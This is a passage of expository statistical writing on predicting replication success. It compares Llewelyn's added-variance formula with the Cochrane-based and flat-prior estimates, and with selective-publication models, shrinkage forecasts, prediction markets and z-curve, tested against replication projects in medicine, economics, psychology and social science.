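*Meta-analysis as a simultaneous inference problem* (Panagiotou, Voorhies and colleagues, 2020) examined 23,561 Cochrane meta-analyses with more than four trials each. It tested whether the pooled evidence supports an effect in at least two of the trials. In essence, the test leaves out each trial in turn and checks whether the rest still give a significant result. In an example from *Quantifying replicability and consistency in systematic reviews* (2019), sixteen of seventeen such analyses were significant, and the one that left out a trial named SYNTAX was not.

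Of the 9,863 meta-analyses with a significant pooled result, 30 percent failed this test, meaning that their significance depended on a single trial. In 46 percent it depended on one or two trials. A meta-analysis can fail the test even when its trials agree, if they are too small and imprecise to establish anything on their own, so these percentages are not replication failure rates. Low power alone would produce this pattern. With a mean power of 29 percent, a meta-analysis of eight trials, the median number here, would contain two or three significant trials on average. The finding is consistent with the low power of trials in the Cochrane model, but bias would explain it equally well, so it cannot confirm the replication probabilities.

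Drug companies often run two trials with the same protocol because regulators want independent confirmation. These twin trials come closest to the exact replication that the model assumes. Röver and Friede (2023), in *Investigating the heterogeneity of "study twins"*, collected 26 such pairs from the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2010 and 2019. Both trials were significant in the same direction in 19 pairs, only one was significant in 3, and neither was in 4. So 38 of the 41 significant trials (93 percent) had a significant twin, compared with the 60 percent that the Cochrane distribution predicts.

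Most of this difference probably reflects power. Four fifths of the 52 twin trials were significant, about the rate trial designers aim for and far above the 29 percent in Cochrane. Companies usually start such trials only after a drug has done well in earlier ones, and a leading journal may be more willing to publish a pair that succeeded. Röver and Friede note that discordant pairs may have gone unpublished or appeared as separate papers, which their search would have missed.

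The twins also offer a check on heterogeneity. In 21 of the 26 pairs (81 percent), each trial's confidence interval contained the other's estimate, close to the 83 percent expected if the true effects were identical. But the check is weak, because the expected figure would still be 74 percent if the true effects varied between trials by as much as the standard error, and 26 pairs are too few to distinguish 74 from 83 percent. The data support the assumption of a common true effect for trials that share a protocol, but they don't exclude moderate variation.

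The two RESPIRE trials, which are outside that sample, show how easily a discordant result can mislead. They tested 14-day and 28-day regimens of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin against flare-ups of a chronic lung disease. The 14-day regimen reduced flare-ups significantly in the first trial (rate ratio 0.61) but not in the second (0.83), while the 28-day regimen reduced them significantly only in the second. Commentators spoke of a failure to reproduce results. But the first 14-day result had a P value of about 0.006, and under the Cochrane distribution a same-size repeat of such a result has only about an even chance of being significant. The difference between the two 14-day estimates is also well within chance (P = 0.22). The 28-day results differ more than chance would easily explain (P = 0.028), so it is reasonable to suspect heterogeneity there.

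Da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2022), in *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004-2018)*, found that 13 of 15 significant results in highly cited clinical papers were significant again in later research. The later effects were about as large on average as the original ones. However, 17 of the 24 replications in their sample were meta-analyses, which usually included the original study, and the search rules favoured larger or better-designed replications. The 87 percent success rate therefore does not contradict a prediction of 0.60 for independent repeats of equal size.

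## Llewelyn's formula that adds the two studies' variances

Huw Llewelyn, a physician in the mathematics department at Aberystwyth University, gets almost the same replication probabilities as van Zwet and Goodman without any data on how large true effects usually are. He keeps the flat prior and uses only the original P value. He concludes that faultless studies should produce the modest replication rates seen in practice, so those rates need not be a sign of bad research.

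The numerical match is real, but it occurs because the formula requires a stronger result from the second study than replication projects do. The match disappears when the second study is larger than the first.

### Why Llewelyn keeps the flat prior

Llewelyn starts from medical diagnosis. If 58 of 100 patients in a trial had lower blood pressure on treatment, a doctor would give a patient picked from those 100 a 0.58 chance of having had lower pressure on treatment, without first choosing a prior. He wants scientists to be able to interpret a whole study's result just as directly.

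Llewelyn (2019), in *Replacing P-values with frequentist posterior probabilities of replication*, argues that the prior for a replication has to be flat by definition. He imagines 101 regions with populations of very different sizes, in which the share of people with a genetic marker runs from 0 to 100 percent. Assistants draw 100,000 record cards at random with replacement from each region and put copies in a separate box for that region. A scientist receives one of the 101 boxes, draws 99 cards and has to guess the share of cards in the box with the marker. Every box holds the same number of cards, so Llewelyn gives each a prior probability of 1/101, regardless of the size of its region.

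The last step is weak because the boxes can hold equal numbers of cards and still end up on the table at different rates. If somebody picks the box by lottery, the prior is flat, but if somebody picks a random person and fetches the box for that person's region, boxes from large regions turn up more often. In medicine, the prior likewise depends on how often researchers test treatments with large, small or negligible effects. In the Cochrane trials, small signal-to-noise ratios are much more common than large ones.

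An infinite flat prior is "improper", because its probabilities cannot add up to 1. In the December 2025 preprint, Llewelyn fixes this by dividing the scale into narrow bins, as a doctor does when recording blood pressure to the nearest millimetre. In his example the bins are 0.01 mmHg wide and run from −4 to +8 mmHg, which gives 1,199 equally likely values. This prior still makes large effects too likely. With a standard error of 1 mmHg, a little over half of it lies on effects that the trial would have at least 80 percent power to detect, whereas only 12 percent of the Cochrane trials have that much power. The bins also don't change the replication probabilities, because Llewelyn's proof of the formula uses an ordinary flat prior and smooth curves.

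His other main assumption is that researchers carried out both studies "impeccably", without bias, errors or changes of method. The 2019 paper has a rough correction for doubts about this. If an investigator suspects that 10 of 100 observations are unreliable, those 10 could all have gone either way, which can move a proportion of 50 percent to 45 or 55, one standard error in either direction. For a one-sided P value of 0.025, the chance that the true effect lies on the wrong side of zero could then be from 0.0015 to 0.17. Llewelyn advises readers who have no estimate of the doubt to treat the calculated probability as an upper limit.

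He presents the correction as a general rule of one standard error for every 10 percent of doubt, but the shift depends on the sample size. With 1,000 observations, the same 10 percent could move the result by more than three standard errors.

### How the formula gives 0.283

In 2019 Llewelyn still put the chance of a second significant result after P = 0.05 at 0.5. He subtracted 1.96 from the first study's z-value and looked up the difference in the normal distribution, so for a two-sided P value of 0.005 he got Φ(2.81 − 1.96) = 0.80. This is post hoc power, and the flat-prior formula gives 0.73.

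Llewelyn (2024), in *Comparing statistical likelihoods with diagnostic probabilities based on directly observed proportions*, accounted for the uncertainty of both studies and got 0.283 for the first time. He compares an ordinary study to an archer shooting from a bobbing boat at a target on land. In a replication, the target is also on a bobbing boat, so the archer hits it less often.

Llewelyn starts from the same forecast as Goodman. For the blood-pressure trial, this is a bell curve centred on 1.96 mmHg with a standard deviation of 1.41 mmHg. Llewelyn divides the second estimate by this combined standard deviation and calls the replication significant if the ratio is above 1.96. The second estimate must therefore exceed about 2.77 mmHg (1.96 × 1.41).

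The threshold of 2.77 is 0.81 mmHg above the centre of the curve, or 0.57 standard deviations, and 28.3 percent of the curve lies beyond it. For any original z-value and two studies of equal size, the added-variance formula is

replication probability = Φ(z/√2 − 1.96)

We can rewrite the flat-prior formula as Φ(z/√2 − 1.39), where 1.39 is 1.96/√2. Llewelyn's formula differs only in subtracting 1.96 instead.

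Llewelyn defends the larger constant by saying that other formulas include the second study's variance twice. That variance widens the forecast and also sets the threshold, because the second estimate has to exceed 1.96 times its own standard error. He thinks the forecast curve already covers every possible second study, including one whose result equals the first, and that using the variance again for the threshold exaggerates the chance of success.

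### The comparison with the Cochrane figures

The table compares the formula with the two columns that van Zwet and Goodman published. All figures are for a replication of the same size as the original study.

| Original P value | Added-variance formula | Cochrane distribution | Flat-prior formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
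| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 0.005 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.001 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

From P = 0.1 to P = 0.001, the added-variance formula is within 0.02 of the Cochrane figure, while the flat-prior formula is 0.18 to 0.23 too high. Beyond the table, the four fitted curves from the *NEJM Evidence* analysis give a Cochrane probability of 0.81 at an original z-value of 4 and 0.95 at 5, and the added-variance formula gives 0.81 and 0.94.

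At P values of 0.3 and 0.5 the formula is too low by 0.04, which is more than a quarter of the Cochrane figure in the first case and more than a third in the second. Llewelyn acknowledges that these two points lie off his curve. (He prints the Cochrane figure for P = 0.3 as 0.16, but van Zwet and Goodman have 0.15.)

He takes the agreement as evidence for his assumptions, including the flat prior and the addition of variances, and says that at least one assumption behind the flat-prior figures must be unrealistic. He finds a similar match with the Open Science Collaboration's 36 percent. His Cochrane comparison, though, is between two models, and the Cochrane model uses the ordinary threshold of 1.96 times the second study's own standard error, so the nearly equal numbers in the two columns are for different events.

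### The dispute on the Datamethods forum

Llewelyn presented the revised preprint on 16 March 2026 in *Trying to understand statistical methods through the lens of replication* (2026), a thread on the statistical methods forum Datamethods. Erik van Zwet replied the next day that Llewelyn was repeating a mistake others had pointed out to him months before. Van Zwet argued that a z-value should follow a standard bell curve if the treatment has no effect, because the 1.96 cutoff is based on that curve, and that Llewelyn's ratio does not follow it. He added that dividing by the second study's own standard error and assuming a flat prior gives Goodman's 1992 result, and said he would not comment further.

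When the two studies are the same size and the treatment does nothing, Llewelyn's ratio has a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of 1. It falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 in about 0.6 percent of studies, compared with 5 percent for an ordinary test at the 0.05 level.

Llewelyn replied on 30 March that he had never meant the ratio as a classical z-value. He called it "a predictive standardisation reflecting uncertainty in both original and replicating studies". He said he uses z-values and P values in their conventional sense in a later appendix of the preprint.

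This reply changes the label but doesn't resolve the difficulty. The later appendix begins with the probability that the predictive ratio exceeds 1.96 and ends with the probability that the second study's P value is at or below the limit. These are the same event only if the second study's P value is calculated from the predictive ratio. Replication teams instead calculate it from their own data with an ordinary test, which doesn't use the original study's standard error.

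The same point answers the complaint that the flat-prior formula uses the second study's variance twice. That variance determines both how far the second estimate may fall from the truth and how large the estimate must be for the team to report significance. The combined standard error is appropriate for testing whether two estimates differ, as in the RESPIRE comparison between the two 14-day results.

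### Two calculations that test the formula

Neither of the next two calculations comes from Llewelyn or van Zwet. In the first, the second blood-pressure trial also has 100 patients, so an estimate of 2.77 mmHg has a two-sided P value of 0.0056. Under a flat prior, 0.283 is therefore the chance that the second trial reaches a P value of about 0.006 or lower. If that trial finds 2.3 mmHg, its P value is 0.02. The Open Science Collaboration or any similar project would record this as a success, but it counts as a failure under the added-variance formula. Under the flat prior, 22 percent of second trials would fall between 1.96 and 2.77 mmHg, which accounts for the whole difference between 0.50 and 0.283.

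Under the Cochrane distribution, the chance of an estimate above the stricter threshold of 2.77 mmHg is only 0.13. So a reader who trusts that distribution cannot accept 0.283 as the probability of the event that Llewelyn's formula describes.

Llewelyn's second calculation is for a larger replication. If the replication has c times as many participants as the original, the formula becomes Φ(z/√(1 + 1/c) − 1.96). He finds that a replication with 200 patients has a 0.36 chance of success and one of unlimited size has a 0.50 chance. He considers 0.50 the more appropriate figure to report because it corresponds to a large community of scientists repeating the study and pooling their results.

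But a trial with a million patients has a standard error of 0.01 mmHg, so a true effect of 1 mmHg would give a z-value of about 100. Under Llewelyn's formula, this still counts as a failure, because the threshold never falls below 1.96 mmHg, the size of the original estimate. The formula also gives two probabilities for the same event. In an unlimited trial, a result with the same sign as the original is always significant, yet the formula gives 0.975 for the same sign and 0.50 for significance. In another post of 30 March, Llewelyn wrote that his expression and van Zwet's agree on the probability of the same sign.

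The 0.50 is instead the chance, under a flat prior, that the original study's signal-to-noise ratio was at least 1.96, meaning that its actual power was at least one half.

Van Zwet and Goodman used the Cochrane model to calculate how large a second study must be for a given chance of success, which provides a check between these extremes. For an original P value of 0.05, the three methods compare as follows.

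| Size of replication relative to original | Cochrane distribution | Added-variance formula | Flat-prior formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 2.6 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| 16.3 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| 133.7 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

The added-variance formula is the closest to the Cochrane figures only in the first two rows, and it is already clearly off in the second. For very large replications, the flat-prior formula is much closer. Llewelyn says that data can test only replications similar in size to the original, and he takes his formula's success at equal sizes as support for his figures for replications of unlimited size. But the model he uses to show that success gives 0.93 for unlimited replications, which contradicts this inference.

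In his opening post, Llewelyn also describes an oddity that he blames on the flat-prior formula. When the original result was not significant, that formula gives a second study of the same size a higher chance of success than his own formula gives an unlimited one. At P = 0.3, for instance, the chances are 0.26 and 0.18. The oddity disappears if we use the flat-prior formula for both studies, because its value for an unlimited study is Φ(z), which is 0.85 at P = 0.3. A larger replication then has a better chance than a small one, as it should.

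### Why the formula still follows the Cochrane figures

The formula has two errors that shift the predicted probability in opposite directions. Its flat prior leaves out shrinkage, which raises the probability, and its threshold is √2 times too high, which lowers it. For P = 0.05, the first error raises the Cochrane figure from 0.29 to 0.50, and the second lowers it to 0.28.

The two errors cancel exactly when the formula for a single bell curve, Φ((s·z − 1.96)/√(1 + s)), equals the added-variance formula. We can solve this equation for s, the share of the original z-value that remains after shrinkage. The last column of the next table shows the average share that remains in the Cochrane trials, again from the four fitted curves.

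| Original P value | Share at which the errors cancel | Average share in Cochrane |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The two columns stay within 0.02 of each other from P = 0.1 to P = 0.001, the range in which Llewelyn's curve follows the Cochrane points. A prior produces this pattern only if the surviving share rises with the z-value at about the right speed. The share rises under the Cochrane mixture because larger z-values are more likely to come from its wider curves, which shrink results less. A single bell curve can't produce the pattern because it shrinks every result by the same factor.

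Below a z-value of about 1.6 the errors no longer cancel. Shrinkage barely changes a small estimate, so leaving it out raises the prediction very little, while the threshold is still too high. For an original estimate of exactly zero, the added-variance formula gives a 0.025 chance of a significant result in a given direction, which would be right only if we knew that the treatment did nothing. Because the true effect could be positive or negative, the chance must be higher, and the Cochrane distribution gives 0.056.

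The formula uses only the original P value, so it doesn't account for the field a study comes from. For a P value of 0.05 it always gives 0.283, even for the phase 3 trials that van Zwet and Gelman selected, where the figure should be 0.42. Its close fit to the whole Cochrane collection is therefore a coincidence, due to the low power of the trials in that collection.

### What the formula implies for sample sizes

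Llewelyn concludes that researchers plan studies much too small. For a trial like the blood-pressure one, with an expected difference of 1.96 mmHg and a standard deviation of 10, the conventional calculation requires 205 patients for 80 percent power. Llewelyn treats the expected difference as the result of an imagined earlier study of the same size as the planned one and applies his formula to the pair. The chance of significance with 205 patients is then only 0.51, and a 0.80 chance requires 409. For a repeat of that trial to have a 0.80 chance as well, he adds a third variance and gets 613.

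Part of this increase is justified, because designers who treat a hoped-for effect as certain overstate their chances. But the flat-prior formula, applied to the same pair of studies, gives 0.73 for 205 patients and reaches 0.80 with 259. Uncertainty about the effect therefore accounts for about 54 of the extra patients, and the higher threshold accounts for the remaining 150.

The imagined earlier study is also a strange way to represent a designer's guess. Its precision improves with the size of the planned trial, so planning to recruit more patients would imply that the designer already knows more about the treatment. If the guess is too optimistic, doubling the sample may not be enough. With a true effect of 1 mmHg instead of 1.96, a trial of 409 patients has an actual power of about 52 percent.

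Drug regulators often require two significant trials. Llewelyn states in the preprint that after a first trial with P = 0.05, a second needs just over four times as many patients for a 0.80 chance of significance. But his own formula gives 0.42 with 100 patients in the first trial and 409 in the second, and it cannot exceed 0.50 however large the second trial is. It gives 0.80 only if both trials have 409 patients and the first still found 1.96 mmHg, which would put its P value far below 0.05. A factor of about four would follow from the flat-prior formula, which Llewelyn rejects.

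## Predictions corrected for selective publication and exaggerated effects

Van Zwet and Goodman could treat the Cochrane z-values as a nearly complete record. Economics and psychology have no such record because their journals publish few nonsignificant results. Several authors have therefore built forecasts that correct for the missing results, or for exaggeration in the published ones, and compared these forecasts with actual replications.

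### A model of selective publication

The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy proposed the model behind much of this work in 2019. It treats a published literature as the outcome of three steps:

1. Each study has a true effect, which comes from a single distribution for the whole field.
2. The study estimates this effect with normally distributed noise.
3. A journal publishes the study with a probability that depends only on its z-value. This probability can jump at the usual significance thresholds, so a z-value of 2.0 may have a much better chance than one of 1.9.

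Only studies that pass the third step are visible, so estimating the rest requires an extra assumption. Andrews and Kasy assume that a study's true effect is independent of its standard error. Small and large studies then examine the same range of effects, and their estimates should differ only in noise. If small effects are rare among the published small studies but common among the large ones, the model attributes the gap to papers that journals rejected or researchers never wrote. Fitting the model means finding the distribution of true effects and the publication probabilities that make the published results most likely. This requires only the original studies, so the replications remain available as a test.

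Vu (2023), in *Why Are Replication Rates So Low?*, fitted the model to the original studies from three replication projects, one each in economics, psychology and social science. He assumed that true effect sizes and standard errors each follow a gamma distribution. In psychology, a result with a P value above 0.10 was about one eightieth as likely to be published as a significant one. In economics, a result with a P value between 0.05 and 0.10 was about one twenty-sixth as likely to enter the sample as a significant one. Part of the gap in economics arises because the replication project selected results that the original authors had called significant.

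The fitted true effects are mostly small. Their average size on the correlation scale, which runs from −1 to 1, is about 0.21 in economics, 0.14 in psychology and 0.05 in social science. The fitted curve for social science implies that about three quarters of all studies, published or not, have a true effect below 0.01, while a few have large ones.

### Why replications miss their planned power

Colin Camerer and colleagues ran the replication projects in economics (2016) and social science (2018). The economics project repeated 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals, testing the most important significant result of each experiment. The social science project repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The economics teams, like those in the Open Science Collaboration's psychology project, treated the original estimate as the true effect and recruited enough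 people to detect it with high probability. Planned power averaged 92 percent in both the economics and psychology projects, but only 61 percent of the economics replications and about 35 percent of the psychology replications in Vu's sample succeeded.

For 90 percent planned power, this rule sets the replication's standard error to the original estimate divided by 3.24, which is 1.96 plus 1.28. The blood-pressure trial found 1.96 mmHg, so a replication would need a standard error of 0.60 mmHg and about 274 patients. If the true effect is also 1.96 mmHg, the replication's z-value has an expected value of 3.24 and a 90 percent chance of exceeding 1.96. If the true effect is half the estimate, 0.98 mmHg, the expected z-value is 1.62 and the chance falls to Φ(1.62 − 1.96), or 37 percent.

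The replicators do not know the true effect, so their chance of success is the power averaged over the possible true effects. For 274 patients, that average is 0.75 with a flat prior and about 0.5 with the Cochrane distribution. A team that claims 90 percent power to replicate this trial is therefore too confident under either prior.

Part of the shortfall from planned power remains even if original estimates are right on average. *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (Vu 2022) gives an example in which many teams study a drug whose true effect is 2.5, with a standard error of 1. Suppose one team finds 2.0 and another finds 3.0. Replicators who plan for 90 percent power recruit more people after the lower estimate, so their actual power is 98 percent. After the higher estimate they recruit fewer, and their actual power is 77 percent. Both estimates miss the true effect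 by 0.5, but average power is 88 percent because power cannot exceed 100 percent. After an estimate of 4.0, actual power would be 53 percent.

In this example, Vu calculates that the replication rate, averaged over all the significant estimates, is 77 percent for each of three sets of journals. The first set prints everything, the second prints only significant results, and the third is five times as likely to print an insignificant result as a significant one. The average published estimate is 2.50 in the first, 2.99 in the second and 1.87 in the third. The replication rate doesn't change because replication projects count only replications of significant results, and the significant results are the same in each case.

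Vu proves that the expected replication rate is below the planned power for any distribution of true effects, provided the planned power is at least about 83 percent. The shortfall is larger when the original studies had low power. Original studies with an actual power of 33 percent replicate about half the time when replicators plan for 90 percent power.

In Vu's fitted models, the exaggeration of significant estimates, a common explanation for the shortfall, contributes little to its average size. It does leave some individual replications too small, as the 37 percent shows. Vu calculates that if journals published every result and teams replicated all of them, noise in the original estimates, combined with the ceiling on power, would still produce 91 percent of the predicted shortfall in economics and 97 percent in psychology. Another 6 to 8 percent comes from original estimates with the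 wrong sign, which almost never replicate.

Selecting significant results adds 3 percent to the gap in economics and reduces it by 5 percent in psychology. Selection exaggerates the estimates, but it also favours studies with larger true effects, which are easier to replicate. These influences nearly cancel, so the net change is small. In economics, the average signal-to-noise ratio is 1.4 among all studies and 2.9 among the significant published ones.

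### Predicted and observed rates in three fields

To predict each project's replication rate, Vu simulated a million studies from the fitted model, applied the publication step, and then simulated replications of the published significant studies using the replicators' sample-size rule.

| Field | Average planned power | Predicted rate | Standard error of prediction | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
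| Economics | 92% | 60.0% | 12.2 points | 61.1% |
| Psychology | 92% | 54.5% | 5.4 points | 34.8% |
| Social science | no single figure | 54.3% | 13.4 points | 57.1% |

The social science project has no single figure because its teams used a stricter rule. In the first stage, they planned for 90 percent power to detect three quarters of the original estimate. For the blood-pressure trial, that would mean about 486 patients. If the true effect were half the estimate, power would then be 58 percent instead of 37. If the first stage failed, the teams added participants until the combined sample had 90 percent power to detect half the original estimate. The predicted and observed rates in the table are for the first stage. After both stages, 13 of the 21 results (62 percent) had replicated.

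The model accounts for the whole shortfall in economics and comes within three percentage points of the observed rate in social science, but neither match is a strong test of the model. With 18 economics studies, the prediction and the observed rate are both so uncertain that any observed rate between about 30 and 90 percent would have been compatible with the model.

In psychology, the model explains about two thirds of the gap between 92 and 35 percent. The remaining 20 points are about two and a half standard errors if we count the uncertainty in both rates, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Vu suggests that the true effects differed between original and replication, that researchers p-hacked (tried several analyses until one was significant), or that the model should treat subfields separately.

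The pattern is similar for the sizes of the replicated effects. Vu's model predicts that the average replication estimate in economics will be 70 percent of the original, and the observed figure was 66 percent. In social science the predicted and observed figures were 53 and 44 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. In psychology they were 64 and 37 percent.

### Replication probability at a given P value

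Vu and Faridani use the same fitted distributions to calculate the replication probability for each P value. Like van Zwet and Goodman, they average the actual power of the studies with that P value. They add a theorem that this average does not depend on selective publication.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 studies have a P value of exactly 0.05, and that 600 of them have a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5 and 400 a ratio of 2.5. A replication of the same size succeeds 7 percent of the time in the first group and 71 percent in the second, so the average is about 33 percent. If journals publish only one in ten results with this P value, they publish about 60 studies from the first group and 40 from the second, because they cannot see the true effects and so reject the same share of each group. The average is therefore still about 33 percent.

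The theorem requires that publication depend only on the size of the z-value. If editors prefer larger samples or more surprising claims among results with the same P value, the mix of true effects among the published results changes, and so does the replication probability. Even when the condition holds, fitting the distribution of true effects to published results without correcting for selective publication gives the wrong weights and therefore the wrong replication probabilities.

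The table gives the results for a replication of the same size as the original, with the Cochrane figures for comparison.

| Original P value | Economics | Psychology | Social science | Cochrane trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| 0.005 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| P value needed for 0.80 | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | about 0.0001 |

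Predictions for economics and psychology are slightly below those for the Cochrane trials at every P value, and predictions for social science are far below them at moderate P values. In social science, 77 percent of results with a P value of 0.05 have less than a 5 percent chance of replicating, compared with 20 percent in economics. This is because the fitted curve puts most true effects almost at zero. The curve is based on 21 studies, so the 0.10 is much less precise than its two decimal places imply.

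Vu and Faridani also calculate how much a replication changes the probability that a true effect is "near null", meaning that a study of the same size would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding it significant. After an economics result with a P value of 0.05, that probability is 16 percent. A successful replication lowers it to 2 percent, but a failed one raises it only to 21 percent, because most replications of modest real effects fail too. In social science the probability starts at 76 percent, then falls to 21 percent after a success or rises to 82 percent after a failure.

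The replications in the three projects were mostly larger than the originals. Vu and Faridani estimate that the expected replication rate in economics would be 49 percent if the replications had matched the original sample sizes, compared with 57 percent under the rule the teams used. The corresponding figures are 46 and 53 percent in both psychology and social science. The increase is modest because the rule adds participants mainly for borderline results. For 92 percent power, a result with an original z-value of 5 needs a replication less than half as large as the original.

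### The comparison with prediction markets

Experts also made forecasts for many of these studies. Before the replications ran, researchers traded contracts that paid out if a given study replicated, and the final price serves as the market's probability of success. Vu and Faridani compared their model with these prices on 70 studies, using the replicators' planned sample sizes.

They first tested calibration by fitting a straight line to the outcomes (1 for success, 0 for failure) against the forecasts. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The data were compatible with perfect calibration for the model (P = 0.76) and gave only weak evidence against it for the markets (P = 0.08), which were too optimistic.

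Their second measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the study replicates and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25. The score is therefore worse when forecasts are poorly calibrated or do not distinguish strong studies from weak ones.

| Field | Prediction markets | Model |
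|---|---|---|
| Social science | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| Economics | 0.226 | 0.188 |
| Psychology | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| Average of the three fields | 0.220 | 0.216 |

The model is at least much cheaper to run than a market, since it uses only the published test statistics. But with 70 studies, its lead of 0.004 could easily be due to chance, and its psychology score of 0.243 is hardly better than always forecasting one half. Someone who knew in advance that 35 percent of the psychology studies would replicate could score about 0.23 by giving every study that probability.

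The model also overpredicts replication success in psychology. At the sample sizes the teams used, it predicts a 53 percent success rate, but only about 35 percent of psychology replications succeeded in Vu's larger sample. The pooled calibration test could easily fail to detect this gap because it includes only about 30 psychology studies and gives the three fields equal weight.

### Forecasts with shrinkage and heterogeneity

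Pawel and Held (2020), in *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, corrected the flat-prior formula without estimating how often journals reject insignificant results. They compared forecasts using the flat prior and forecasts using shrinkage, each with and without heterogeneity.

Their shrinkage uses a prior centred on zero, with a width taken from the original result. It multiplies the original estimate by 1 − 1/z², or by zero if the z-value is below 1. For the blood-pressure trial this factor is 0.74, so the best guess for the true effect falls from 1.96 to 1.45 mmHg, and the probability that a same-size trial replicates falls from 0.50 to 0.35. For a z-value of 4, the factor is 0.94.

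Pawel and Held model heterogeneity by letting the true effect in each study vary around a common average, with a standard deviation of 0.08 on the transformed correlation scale. They could not estimate this standard deviation from a single original study, so they chose a value that seemed plausible for close replications. It lies at the 34th percentile of 497 estimates from psychological meta-analyses. For a correlation study with 100 participants and a P value of 0.05, allowing for heterogeneity lowers the replication probability from 0.35 to 0.30.

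They tested the forecasts on the same three projects and on a fourth, which replicated experiments in philosophy. (Philosophers run these mostly to find out how ordinary people judge moral or conceptual questions.)

| Project | Replications | Significant | Expected, flat prior | Expected, shrinkage and heterogeneity | Brier score, flat prior | Brier score, shrinkage and heterogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
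| Economics | 18 | 11 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 0.271 | 0.227 |
| Philosophy | 31 | 23 | 27.8 | 24.1 | 0.193 | 0.148 |
| Psychology | 73 | 24 | 55.4 | 45.9 | 0.394 | 0.289 |
| Social science | 21 | 13 | 19.9 | 17.6 | 0.346 | 0.272 |

The flat prior gave forecasts that were too optimistic in all four projects. Of the four versions, the one with both corrections performed best in every project. Its forecasts were good in economics and philosophy, but in psychology and social science they were worse than always forecasting a 50% chance of success. In psychology, it predicted almost twice as many successes as were observed.

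Pawel and Held's correction is too weak for the social science studies because it shrinks each estimate using only that study's result. An estimate with a z-value of 1.96 shrinks by 26 percent whether the journal publishes every result or only the significant ones. Vu instead fits a selective-publication model to the whole literature and estimates that most social science effects are close to zero. Vu therefore predicts a 54 percent success rate for the first stage, while Pawel and Held predict 84 percent over both stages. In psychology, even Vu's stronger correction gives a forecast well above the observed rate.

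Pawel and Held found that a heterogeneity larger than 0.08 would have given better forecasts in psychology and social science. True effects may vary more in those fields, but a larger value also widens the forecast, so it could equally be compensating for exaggeration that the shrinkage fails to remove. They suggest that philosophy did better because the field is young and accepts null results, or because its early studies looked at obvious effects. The average effect in the philosophy project fell only from 0.39 to 0.34 on replication, while in the other three projects it roughly halved.

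Pawel and Held's results also cast doubt on the tie between the model and the prediction markets. They give the social science market a Brier score of 0.114, compared with 0.190 in Vu and Faridani. In their data, every study that replicated had a price above about 0.55 and every study that failed had a price below it. Part of the difference may come from counting successes after both stages, but that adds only one success, which cannot explain much of it. If we replace the market scores for economics and social science with those from Pawel and Held, the markets' average over the three fields becomes 0.200, which is better than the model's 0.216. The safer conclusion is that traders had useful information about the social science experiments that the P values did not contain.

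### Z-curve

Another approach, the z-curve, uses only the significant results and does not model what journals do with the others. Ulrich Schimmack and colleagues developed it to estimate how many of a set of published results would replicate, given their P values. The method converts each P value to a z-value, discards everything below 1.96, and fits a mixture of curves to the rest. It then uses the shape of the remaining distribution to extrapolate to the discarded part. If most significant z-values are far above 1.96, the studies probably had high power. If they cluster just above it, many nonsignificant results are probably missing.

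The fit gives two percentages. The expected replication rate is the average actual power of the significant studies, which is the share that should succeed if repeated exactly with the same sample size. The expected discovery rate is the average power of all the studies run, including unpublished ones. It is lower because studies with higher power are more likely to reach significance.

In *How Can I Study from Below, that which Is Above?*, Sotola (2023) compared both percentages with the results of six replication projects in psychology and social science. Of the 163 original results whose P values he could extract, 85 (52 percent) had replicated, according to the teams that repeated them. Two of the projects had too few P values for a separate fit.

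| Project | P values | Observed rate | Expected replication rate (95% interval) | Expected discovery rate (95% interval) | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality and life outcomes | 33 | 76% | 94% (78 to 100) | 75% (42 to 100) | 85% |
| Social science | 21 | 57% | 59% (29 to 90) | 42% (5 to 91) | 50% |
| Many Labs 2 | 28 | 50% | 46% (25 to 75) | 14% (5 to 65) | 30% |
| Open Science Collaboration | 66 | 42% | 58% (39 to 77) | 44% (7 to 71) | 51% |
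| All six projects | 163 | 52% | 62% (47 to 74) | 38% (10 to 65) | 51% |

Sotola expected the replication rate to be too high, because no repeat is exact, and the discovery rate to be too low. He therefore recommends the midpoint, which is within two points of the observed rate for the 163 studies combined. This close match overstates the midpoint's accuracy, because its errors in the separate projects (9 points too high, 7 too low, 20 too low and 9 too high) mostly cancel when he pools the data. The midpoint is also very uncertain, because the interval for the discovery rate runs from 10 to 65 percent.

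Another weakness of the comparison is that most replications were larger than the originals. The expected replication rate assumes repeats of the same size, so larger samples should push the observed rate above it. In the Open Science Collaboration data, the observed rate was instead 16 points below it. Vu's prediction for psychology was also too high, although the two methods correct for selection differently.

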